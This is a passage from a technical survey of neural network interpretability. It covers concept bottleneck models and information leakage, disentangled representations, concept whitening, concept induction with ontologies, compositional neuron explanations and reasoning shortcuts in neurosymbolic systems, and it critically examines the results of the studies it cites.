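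Alignment allows several units to encode the same concept. If one unit stores a temperature in Celsius and another stores it in Fahrenheit, a person can trace both to the same concept. For concepts that need several units, such as a position in polar coordinates, Marconato and colleagues propose a looser version, which requires that a person can anticipate how the group of units changes. They acknowledge that this depends on the person's knowledge and that checking it would take user studies.

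The looser version also covers concepts that influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature should change the colour unit as well. Alignment preserves this link, whereas a method that forces its units to be statistically independent would tend to weaken it.

Without alignment, naming the parts of a network can take far more labelled examples. For ℓ yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that it may take up to 2^ℓ examples if the network mixes the concepts, but only about ℓ if the network is aligned. With 20 concepts, that is up to about a million examples compared with about 20.

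### Concept labels and loud factors

Methods that start from human labels and methods that separate factors fail in different ways. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds on two sets of computer-generated images. The methods included a concept bottleneck model, which learns labelled concepts directly; CME, which extracts concepts from the hidden layers of an existing classifier; and a weakly supervised VAE, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors.

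The bottleneck model and the VAE both needed labels for almost 40 per cent of the training images to reach an average concept accuracy above 60 per cent, though the bottleneck model generally made better use of its labels. CME used only 500 labelled images, about 1 per cent, but its accuracy on a concept fell when the classifier's original task depended less on that concept. For example, a classifier that only has to recognise hearts need not preserve the difference between a square and an ellipse.

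The VAE learns by reconstructing images, so it favours factors that change many pixels, which Kazhdan and colleagues call loud concepts. They tested it and the bottleneck model on objects at four horizontal and four vertical positions, either close together or far apart. When the positions were far apart, the VAE learned the other concepts much less well, while the bottleneck model was far less affected. Colour could also be loud or quiet, depending on how far apart the colours' red-green-blue values were. Green, for example, is further from purple than from turquoise. The choice of colours strongly affected how well the models learned the colour concept.

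The size of a change in pixels is a poor measure of its importance. A hairline fracture alters very little of an X-ray, but a doctor would probably mention it first. A method that separates factors without concept labels may therefore do well on average and still miss the factor most important to the explanation.

### One unit for each labelled concept

A concept bottleneck model makes the connection between unit and concept part of the design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of a network to have one neuron per labelled concept, and the rest of the network had to make its prediction from that layer alone. They used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird. They tried three kinds of training:

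- Independent training teaches the label predictor, the part after the bottleneck, with the true concept values.
- Sequential training teaches it with the values that an already trained concept predictor outputs.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce the label error plus λ times the concept error.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the X-rays, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-step scale, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. It misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. It got about 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, while linear classifiers that read the same attributes from an ordinary network got about 9 per cent wrong.

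A bottleneck also makes it easy to test whether the network uses a unit, because one can correct the unit's value and see if the prediction improves. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. The label predictor had learned to use something other than the clinical concepts that the model's units were named after.

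High accuracy before a correction doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray model's label predictor with a linear one, accuracy on concepts and labels stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### How other information leaks into a concept unit

A concept unit usually outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, so its output can also carry information about other things. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a model with only two concepts, "4" and "5", that had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always zero and couldn't help with the task, but the predicted probabilities could. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than an 8 does, so the unit for "4" might output 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001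 for an 8. The label predictor could then learn that 0.02 means "odd".

This is leakage too, though of information about the label and not about another concept. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concept values and ĉ the probabilities. If odd and even digits are equally common, knowing that every concept is zero leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If the probabilities reduce this to 0.2 bits, the leakage is 0.8 bits.

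*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the effect with artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. A model that used concept probabilities still classified the data with high accuracy. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no reduced its accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

Rounding may not always prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition, because they learn the concepts separately from the task. *Promises and Pitfalls* suggests that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. The second view seems safer, since a detector's mistakes can carry information. If the unit for "4" wrongly outputs "yes" for some 9s and never for an even digit, then a "yes" still reveals that the digit is odd.

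Leakage can also appear when the inputs change. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns the shape and size of white figures that are always in the centre of the image. Later the figures appear near the corners, and a new classifier has to tell figures in the top right from those in the bottom left using only the shape and size units. The classifier does better than chance, so the units must carry some information about position.

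Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned units can't leak in this way. Their converse claim, that zero leakage shows the units contain no information about the other factors, seems to be mistaken. If the only other factor a unit encodes is vertical position, and the label depends only on horizontal position, the measured leakage is zero even though the unit is impure. A test with one label can therefore reveal leakage but can't rule it out.

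### Leakage in recent models

Much recent work tries to measure leakage when the true concepts do help predict the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label. It trains one classifier on their true values and another on the values the model predicts. If the predicted values give better results, they must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this extra information with trained classifiers and find that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They tested this mainly on synthetic data.

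More flexible concept units tend to leak more. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this may make it less interpretable than a standard bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs by subtracting the information in the true concept values from the information in the predicted ones:

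| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run of each design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The energy-based model's leakage score is almost perfect only because the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model also depends on the concepts it reports.

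*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes other models, in which the label predictor receives both the concepts and an unrestricted representation of the input. The added representation can help when the list of concepts is incomplete. However, Koh and colleagues had already noted that this design prevents a clean correction of one concept, because the unrestricted representation may also carry that concept and keep its old value.

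*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* suggests that leakage between concepts may even help a model correct its errors. If a branch hides a bird's wing, for example, the unit for belly colour might contain information about the wing. This improves the prediction but makes the explanation misleading, since it would attribute evidence about the wing to the belly.

### Concept whitening and correlated concepts

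Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, tries to keep concepts apart within a layer. It first whitens the layer's activations, which leaves the units uncorrelated and with equal variances. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the method then rotates the axes to make example images of each concept activate the axis reserved for that concept as strongly as possible.

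In case B, this could turn the sum and difference neurons back into one neuron for shape and one for colour. Ordinary whitening couldn't do this, because those neurons are already uncorrelated when shape and colour are independent and vary equally. The labelled examples provide the information needed to choose the right rotation.

But uncorrelated units can still depend on each other, as the neurons in case B do when the four figures are equally common. *Promises and Pitfalls* reports that units in concept whitening models can also depend on each other despite being uncorrelated, and that a single unit can still encode several concepts.

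Concepts that often occur together cause a further problem. Suppose that hooked beaks and meat eating have a correlation of 0.8 in a dataset of birds. Two uncorrelated units can't both match these concepts exactly. If the method treats the concepts equally, each unit can have a correlation of at most about 0.89 with its own concept, and it then also has a correlation of about 0.45 with the other concept.

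### Concepts found after training

When nobody has labelled the concepts, researchers can search a trained network for directions that might represent them. Leemann and colleagues ask when such a search is certain to find the true factors. They assume that the network's activations are e = Dz, where z lists the factors and D is an unknown mixture. The search should find a matrix M such that

Me = PSz

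Here S only rescales the factors and P only reorders them, so each discovered direction carries exactly one factor.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate factors if they are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. But real factors are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues describe a classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training images had dark backgrounds. An explanation that treated the jack-o'-lantern and the dark background as one concept would hide this error.

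Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA) both use the effect of each factor on the image. DMA looks for directions that respond to separate sets of pixels, such as a bird's head and its wings. IMA allows the pixels to overlap but requires the patterns of change to be at right angles. This requirement is less restrictive, so IMA needs a further condition. For example, suppose two factors control the brightness of the left and right halves of the sky and always have equally strong effects. Their sum and difference also produce patterns at right angles, so IMA can't distinguish them from the original factors. DMA can, because the sum and difference each change both halves and so don't affect separate sets of pixels.

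Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on VAEs trained with correlated factors. They used Eastwood and Williams's framework to score the match with the true factors from 0 to 1. For a β-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, the score was 0.50 for the original units, 0.57 after ICA and 0.64 after DMA. DMA or IMA gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the other, DMA lowered a FactorVAE's score from 0.71 to 0.56.

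The best method for a classifier depended on whether the factors were correlated. ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when they were uncorrelated, but DMA scored 0.39 and ICA 0.31 when the colours were correlated. Without labels, a user would find it hard to know which situation applies. Even the better scores are far from 1, although Leemann and colleagues note that a perfect score is usually unattainable because the networks encode some factors nonlinearly.

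They also applied DMA to a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds. One direction ran from mainly black birds to mainly white ones, which is easy to understand. But these photographs come with no list of the factors that generated them, so the researchers could only compare the directions with human descriptions. For networks trained on such data, a match with human concepts is often the only evidence that a method has separated the factors.

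### Single factors in the brain

Recordings from animals suggest that single neurons sometimes carry separate factors. In a 2021 study, Irina Higgins, who had led the work on β-VAE, and her colleagues compared the latents of a β-VAE trained on faces with neurons in a face patch, a region of the macaque brain that responds to faces. Single neurons corresponded closely to single latents, which carried recognisable properties such as age and gender. The match was better than for the other models they tried, including deep classifiers. Comparing whole populations wouldn't have shown that single neurons matched single latents, because rotating the axes leaves the information in a population unchanged.

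James Whittington and colleagues offered an explanation in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2023). They proved that two constraints push neurons towards single factors: firing rates can't be negative, and both activity and connections use energy. The four figures from cases A and B illustrate the part about activity. Suppose the figures are equally common and energy use is the sum of the squared activations. Average energy use is then 1 in both cases if activations can be negative. If they can't, the second neuron in case B needs a constant of 0.71 added to its output, because it would otherwise be −0.71 for a red circle. This raises the average in case B to 1.5, while the average in case A remains 1.

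How much energy a brain saves by separating factors depends on which combinations occur. If there are no red circles, the second neuron in case B never becomes negative and needs no constant, so the two cases use the same amount of energy. Separating factors therefore saves less energy when they depend on each other in the world, and Whittington and colleagues use their theory to explain why some neurons mix factors.

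The same reasoning could apply to artificial networks with ReLU neurons if training penalises large activations and weights. It applies less well to the gated neurons in most recent language models, because their activations can be negative, so a mixed neuron doesn't need a constant that would increase the penalty.

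## Explanation by symbolic reasoning

Work on single neurons and on disentangled representations usually ends with a name for a unit, such as "red" or "V shape". Readers can draw conclusions from the name only by adding what they already know about red things or V shapes. A symbolic explanation is instead written in a formal language, so a program can combine it with background knowledge to derive consequences.

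The background knowledge is usually an ontology, a collection of formal statements about classes of things and the relations between them. Suppose an ontology contains the statements that every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal. If someone has labelled an image "spaniel", the program can derive that the image contains an animal. The explanation "this neuron activates for images that contain an animal" therefore predicts that the neuron activates for images labelled "spaniel", even though it doesn't mention spaniels. In the word list that CLIP-Dissect searches, "spaniel" and "animal" would be two unconnected entries. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet reserve the term "neurosymbolic" for methods in which symbols with a well-defined meaning take part directly in learning or inference, so attaching words to neurons wouldn't qualify.

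Researchers often write these statements in description logic, the family of languages behind OWL, the web standard for ontologies. For example, the expression

Image ⊓ ∃contains.(Dog ⊔ Cat)

stands for all images that contain at least one dog or cat. The symbol ⊓ means "and", ⊔ means "or", and ∃ means "at least one".

### How concept induction finds a formula

Concept induction searches for such an expression automatically. To explain a neuron, researchers proceed as follows:

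1. They run the network on images whose contents people have labelled, and record the neuron's activation for each one.
2. They put the images that activate the neuron strongly into a positive set, P, and those that activate it weakly or not at all into a negative set, N.
3. They connect each image to an ontology, K, through its labels.
4. A program searches for a class expression, E, that K implies for every image in P and for no image in N.
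5. If no expression separates the sets perfectly, the program ranks the candidates by a score such as coverage.

coverage(E) = (images in P that satisfy E + images in N that don't) / (all images in P and N)

Suppose three images labelled "spaniel", "tabby" and "horse" strongly activate a neuron, and three labelled "lamp", "sofa" and "car" don't activate it. The expression "contains a dog" correctly classifies the spaniel and the three images that don't activate the neuron, so its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. "Contains an animal" has a coverage of 1, although "animal" isn't among the labels. If the ontology didn't include the class "animal", the best expression the search could find would be "spaniel or tabby or horse".

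The result also depends on complete labels. For an image in N, the only requirement is that the ontology does not imply E, so a dog that nobody labelled is treated as absent.

A useless expression can have very high coverage if N is much larger than P. With 20 positive and 980 negative images, an expression that no image satisfies classifies all 980 negatives correctly and has a coverage of 0.98. Averaging the success rates for P and N would avoid this problem, because this expression would then score 0.5.

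### The ADE20K study

Researchers at Kansas State University and Bowie State University applied the method to a network that recognises scenes. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan et al., 2024) introduced the approach, and *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan et al., 2026) extended it.

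They trained a ResNet50V2 on ten kinds of scene from ADE20K, a dataset of images with detailed object labels. The network reached 86 per cent accuracy on validation images. They then studied the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer, 14 of which never activated. For each remaining neuron, P contained the images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, and N those that produced at most 20 per cent. The ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. The search program, ECII, is faster than earlier ones but covers fewer kinds of expression.

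To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it. They confirmed the label if at least 80 per cent of the retrieved images activated the neuron. For neuron 1, which ECII had labelled "crosswalk", 165 of 186 images (88.7 per cent) did. Any activation above zero seems to have counted. The captions give a threshold of 80 per cent of the maximum, but the percentages match those given elsewhere in the article for activations above zero.

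They kept another fifth of the retrieved images for a Mann–Whitney U significance test, which ranks all images by activation and checks whether those retrieved with the neuron's label tend to rank above those retrieved with other labels. Neuron 1's median activation was 4.13 for crosswalk images and 0 for the others.

Labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 underwent the same tests. GPT-4 received the object labels of the positive images and of a few negative images, and had to name what distinguished the two groups.

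| Method | Source of labels | Neurons confirmed | Distinct labels confirmed | Neurons that also passed the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 2 million Wikipedia classes | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common English words | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | free wording | 27 | 14 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the best of the three methods, largely because it produced the most distinct labels. But GPT-4 found acceptable labels for more neurons, and one of its two failures may be due to a misprint, since a z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the reported 0.164. Distinct labels are also more informative only if the neurons really differ. Many of GPT-4's labels were scenes the network had learned to recognise, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", and several neurons in the network's last hidden layer could well respond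 to the same scene.

The researchers also value concept induction because one can trace each label through explicit logical steps, whereas GPT-4 is itself opaque. This helps in checking how a label came about, but it didn't make the labels easier to understand. In their experiment, human participants found GPT-4's concepts more comprehensible than ECII's, and explanations written by people were better than both.

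Coverage was a poor predictor of which labels would be confirmed, averaging 0.993 for the 20 confirmed neurons and 0.992 for the other 30. The label "paper towels and jar" for neuron 60 had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images activated the neuron. A classifier that used all 64 neurons could still detect paper towels with 92 per cent accuracy, so the layer carried information about them.

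The 80 per cent rule has a different weakness because it ignores how often the neuron activates for other things. Neuron 43 counted as a detector of central reservations, the strips that divide a road, because 95.5 per cent of the relevant images activated it, but so did 85 per cent of the images retrieved with other labels. Groups of neurons were more specific. All four neurons linked to skyscrapers were active together for 80.6 per cent of skyscraper images and only 13.1 per cent of others, whereas one of these neurons alone activated for 98.7 per cent of skyscraper images and 70.4 per cent of others.

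Dalal and colleagues use such percentages as error margins but misinterpret them. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum for 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet. They conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. But if only one image in 100 shows a buffet, false detections would outnumber correct ones by at least 12 to 1.

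### Two applications in 2026

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another dataset, SUN2012, and another network, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the significance test. The 32 neurons had 24 distinct labels. "Snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise, appeared six times.

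This is good evidence that the procedure works on more than one network, but it doesn't show that InceptionV3 is easier to interpret than ResNet50V2, because the dataset and the number of test images also changed. Some of the labels are strange. One neuron passed as a detector of "broccoli and cheese", and 95 per cent of the relevant test images activated it, compared with 39.5 per cent of the others. The neuron may respond to food in general, since a label can pass this test even if it is much too narrow.

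In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used a very different ontology. They studied networks that classify crops, weeds and plant diseases, sometimes from background alone. On one dataset, networks could tell crops from weeds with 86 to 92 per cent accuracy using patches of 20 by 20 pixels, though most patches showed little or nothing relevant. The researchers wanted to know which visual properties of these patches the hidden neurons responded to.

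Object labels are of little use for a patch of soil, so they described each patch with 338 measurements of texture, edges and other properties. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in the ontology. An induced expression could then state, for example, that a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150. They tested each expression on patches that they hadn't used to find it. An expression passed if the patches that satisfied it activated the neuron significantly more than the other patches did, with at least a medium effect size.

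The study considered 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. Of these, 48,013 reached the statistical test and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4 per cent of those tested and 12.5 per cent of the total. At a significance level of 0.05, about 2,400 tests would pass by chance even if no expression had any connection with its neuron, so chance can't explain most of the passes.

The average pass rate fell from 40.2 per cent in the middle layers to 12 per cent in the deepest. Part of this decline may come from the choice of measurements, because Dalal and colleagues tested the two most successful families, edges and Gabor textures, only in the middle layers. But the pass rate for Tamura texture, which they tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55.2 to 33.6 per cent. They had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families to test in which layers, an awkward choice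 for a method whose appeal is that every step is open to inspection.

Networks that relied more on background didn't have more neurons with a successful expression. The results also don't show whether the networks use the properties these expressions describe, as the researchers acknowledge. For one family of shape measurements, every expression the program returned was "Thing", the class that contains everything. A formal language gives an expression exact consequences, but even a successful expression about an interval of texture values may mean little to a farmer.

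### "Cat or car" as an explanation

The two-part labels in the ADE20K study join concepts with "and", so they describe one kind of image more narrowly. A label for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image needs "or". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas allowed "and", "or" and "not". They used the IoU score from Network Dissection, but applied it to whole formulas. Their program takes the highest-scoring single concepts, combines each with further concepts, keeps the highest-scoring formulas and repeats this up to a set length. One formula it found was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

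Mu and Andreas found some neurons whose formulas described a coherent but abstract visual concept and others whose formulas combined unrelated concepts. In a language network, many neurons responded to shallow cues in the wording. The formulas also helped predict errors. When an object named in a neuron's formula was pasted into a picture, the network's answer could change in the expected way.

For InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, such a search might return "cat OR car". This formula describes the neuron without changing it and without requiring a concept common to cats and cars. Cammarata instead looked for a common concept and proposed the V shape, while methods such as DUNE would try to split the neuron into a cat unit and a car unit.

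Part of the attraction of "or" is that it easily improves the score. Suppose the neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, of which 400 lie on cats and 400 on cars, and the images contain 2,000 pixels of each. "Cat" alone has an IoU of 400/2,600, or 0.15, and "cat OR car" has 800/4,200, or 0.19. In general, adding a concept with "or" changes the score from a/b to

(a + x) / (b + y)

where x is the number of newly covered pixels inside the neuron's region and y the number outside it. The score rises whenever x/y is greater than a/b. At 0.19, a new concept helps if more than 16 per cent of its pixels lie in the region. At 0.04, the cut-off in Network Dissection, about 4 per cent is enough. The worse a formula fits, the easier it is to improve it by adding another loosely related concept.

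Adding a different kind of term can reveal more. If 1,800 of the cat and car pixels belong to round shapes that never activate the neuron, "(cat OR car) AND NOT round" has an IoU of 800/2,400, or 0.33. The improvement suggests that the neuron responds to shape. The search can find this formula only if "round" is a labelled concept. An ontology connected to images only through object names could not be used to find the V shape.

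A long enough disjunction (a formula whose parts are joined by "or") can describe any neuron perfectly without explaining it. If 50 images activate a neuron and each has its own combination of labels, a formula with 50 parts can cover exactly those images. Such a formula only lists known cases and gives almost no information about which other images would activate the neuron.

"Cat OR car" is much better than that, because it applies to cats and cars that nobody has tested. It can explain why a particular photograph activated the neuron, such as because it contains a car, but not why cats and cars share a neuron. That requires a connection between the two parts. Background knowledge sometimes provides one, as "animal" does for spaniels, tabbies and horses. The parts can also have a common consequence. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" explains a driver's behaviour well because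 both require the driver to stop, although they look nothing alike. The equivalent evidence for a neuron would be that later neurons use its output in the same way for cats as for cars.

A disjunction can also turn out to be false. Flames and the corner of a pool table reportedly activate neuron 4e:55, which is evidence that "cat OR car" is incomplete. Adding "OR flame OR pool table" would only lengthen the list.

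The same choice arises for the crosswalk neuron in the ADE20K study. One of ECII's lower-ranked labels for it was "bush", and 48 per cent of the images retrieved with that label activated the neuron, so one could label it "crosswalk OR bush". GPT-4 labelled the same neuron "street scene", and 92.1 per cent of the images for that label activated it, slightly more than for "crosswalk". Streets often have both crosswalks and bushes, so the broader concept is probably a better explanation than the disjunction.

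### Mapping a network to an ontology

Concept induction starts with a neuron and looks for an expression that describes it. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite instead started with the concepts in an ontology and trained a small classifier to detect each one from a network's activations. A reasoning program can then combine the detected concepts with the ontology to justify the network's output.

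Their test case was pictures of trains. Suppose a network has to recognise trains of "type B", and an ontology contains these statements:

- A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.
- A freight train with more than three wagons is a long freight train.
- Every long freight train is of type B.

If the classifiers detect two freight wagons and five wagons in total, the program can derive that the train is of type B and list the statements it used, so that a user can check each one. If the network outputs "not type B" for the same picture, the contradiction shows that the network, a classifier or the ontology is wrong.

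The concepts need not correspond to single neurons, so the explanation can still use a layer that mixes them, as case B does with its sum and difference of shape and colour. But the classifiers add their own errors. If each of the two observations is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time.

A valid derivation also doesn't show how the network reached its answer. The network might recognise type B from the colour of the wheels while its activations also happen to carry information about freight wagons. The explanation would then give a good reason to believe that the train is of type B, but the network wouldn't have used it.

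### Logic Explained Networks

In *Logic Explained Networks* (2023), Gabriele Ciravegna, Pietro Barbiero and colleagues built networks from which one can extract logical formulas. The inputs are already concepts, with values between 0 and 1, and training pushes the network to use only a few of them for each class. To extract the formula for a class, one rounds the concept values to true or false, notes which combinations lead to that class, and joins them with "or".

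Suppose the network's output for "parrot" depends on three concepts: a hooked beak, bright feathers and eating meat. The network predicts "parrot" for two combinations:

(hooked beak AND bright feathers AND NOT eats meat) OR (hooked beak AND NOT bright feathers AND NOT eats meat)

The two parts look like two kinds of parrot but differ only in the feathers, so the formula simplifies to a single rule, "hooked beak AND NOT eats meat". A program can prove that the two versions are equivalent, which is an advantage of working in logic.

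Such a network can serve as the classifier itself, or it can learn to imitate another classifier and so provide formulas for it. In the second case, the formulas describe the classifier only as accurately as the network imitates it. Rounding can also discard information that the network uses. If the network treats a "hooked beak" value of 0.55 differently from one of 0.95, a formula can't reproduce the difference, because both values round to 1. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a similar problem.

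### Right answers from wrong concepts

Logic Explained Networks learn a rule from given concepts. In some neurosymbolic systems, people instead supply the rule, and the network has to learn the concepts from examples that carry only the final label. The rule often doesn't guarantee that the network's concepts have their intended meaning.

The simplest counterexample uses two bits and the exclusive-or rule, by which the label is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Suppose a network learns to read both bits from an image but swaps 0 and 1 in each:

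| True bits | True label | Bits the network reads | Label the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network predicts every label correctly while getting every bit wrong. Further training on such labels would not correct it, because it makes no label errors to learn from. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analyse these solutions, known as reasoning shortcuts, and ask when a rule and its labels exclude them.

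The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the network's structure. If the network reads both bits from the whole image, it can map each of the four true combinations to either of the two combinations with the same label. That gives 2⁴, or 16, ways to get every label right, only one of which has the right concepts. If the network has to read each bit from its own part of the image, only two ways remain, the correct one and one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Keeping the factors separate therefore removes all the shortcuts except this swap.

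A single image with a labelled bit would rule out the swap, and so would a second task. For example, if the network also had to predict whether both bits are 1, swapping 0 and 1 would turn (1, 1) into (0, 0) and give a wrong answer.

Marconato and colleagues also give an example from driving, where the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly, because either is enough reason to stop, so the mistake stays hidden. If the network is then used in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights, the same mistake could make the vehicle drive into a pedestrian.

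Shortcuts are a serious problem for explanation because the formula itself looks correct. It is short, it agrees with every label, and the network uses it. Only comparing the network's concepts with the true ones would reveal the error.

### Measuring a symbolic explanation

Formulas, like labels, need several measures because each measure misses some kind of error. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) recommends reporting accuracy, faithfulness and how well a system satisfies its logical constraints.

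Coverage describes only the images used in the search, and it is bound to look good on them because the search chooses the expression with the highest coverage.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the formula and the network agree. It differs from accuracy, which compares the formula with the correct labels. If a network classifies a toucan as a parrot, a faithful formula should do the same. Like coverage, fidelity can be misleading for rare classes. If a network classifies 100 of 1,000 pictures as parrots, a formula that is never true agrees with it on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90 per cent even though its F1 score is 0.

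Length is a rough measure of how easy a formula is to understand. It also helps to identify formulas that only list cases, because they grow with each new case. But length depends on the vocabulary. The V shape takes one symbol if the ontology has a class for it and an open-ended list of objects if it doesn't. It is therefore fair to compare the lengths of formulas only if they draw on the same concepts.

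Confirmation on new data is the most convincing of these tests, because "paper towels and jar" would have passed on coverage and length alone. The new data should include images that satisfy the formula and images that don't. Images from a web search tend to be typical examples of a concept, and they can differ from the original data in other ways. For example, many of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, whereas ADE20K consists of photographs.

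The shuffling check that ConceptTracer applies to single labels would also be useful for formulas. If a search on shuffled data finds a formula of the same length that fits almost as well, the original formula scores well mainly because the search tried so many candidates.

### The three approaches compared

The table compares the symbolic approach with the study of single neurons and the search for disentangled representations.

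| | Single neurons | Disentangled representations | Symbolic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a neuron, one of its poles, or a direction that replaces it | a latent variable or a group of them | a neuron, a group of neurons or the network's output |
| Vocabulary | labelled concepts, a word list or free text | factors that vary in the data, with or without names | classes and relations in an ontology, or a fixed list of concepts |
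| Form of statement | "This neuron detects V shapes" | "This unit carries colour and nothing else" | "The neuron activates if the image contains a cat or a car" |
| Treatment of a neuron for cats and cars | look for a common concept, or split the neuron | learn separate units for the factors it mixes | describe it with a formula and leave it unchanged |
| Test | predict activations on new inputs, or change the neuron and observe the output | compare the units with known factors | derive which inputs satisfy the formula and check them against the network |
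| Typical failure | a label that fits only the strongest examples | units that mix the true factors in a way the data can't reveal | a formula that only lists cases, or a correct rule applied to wrong concepts |
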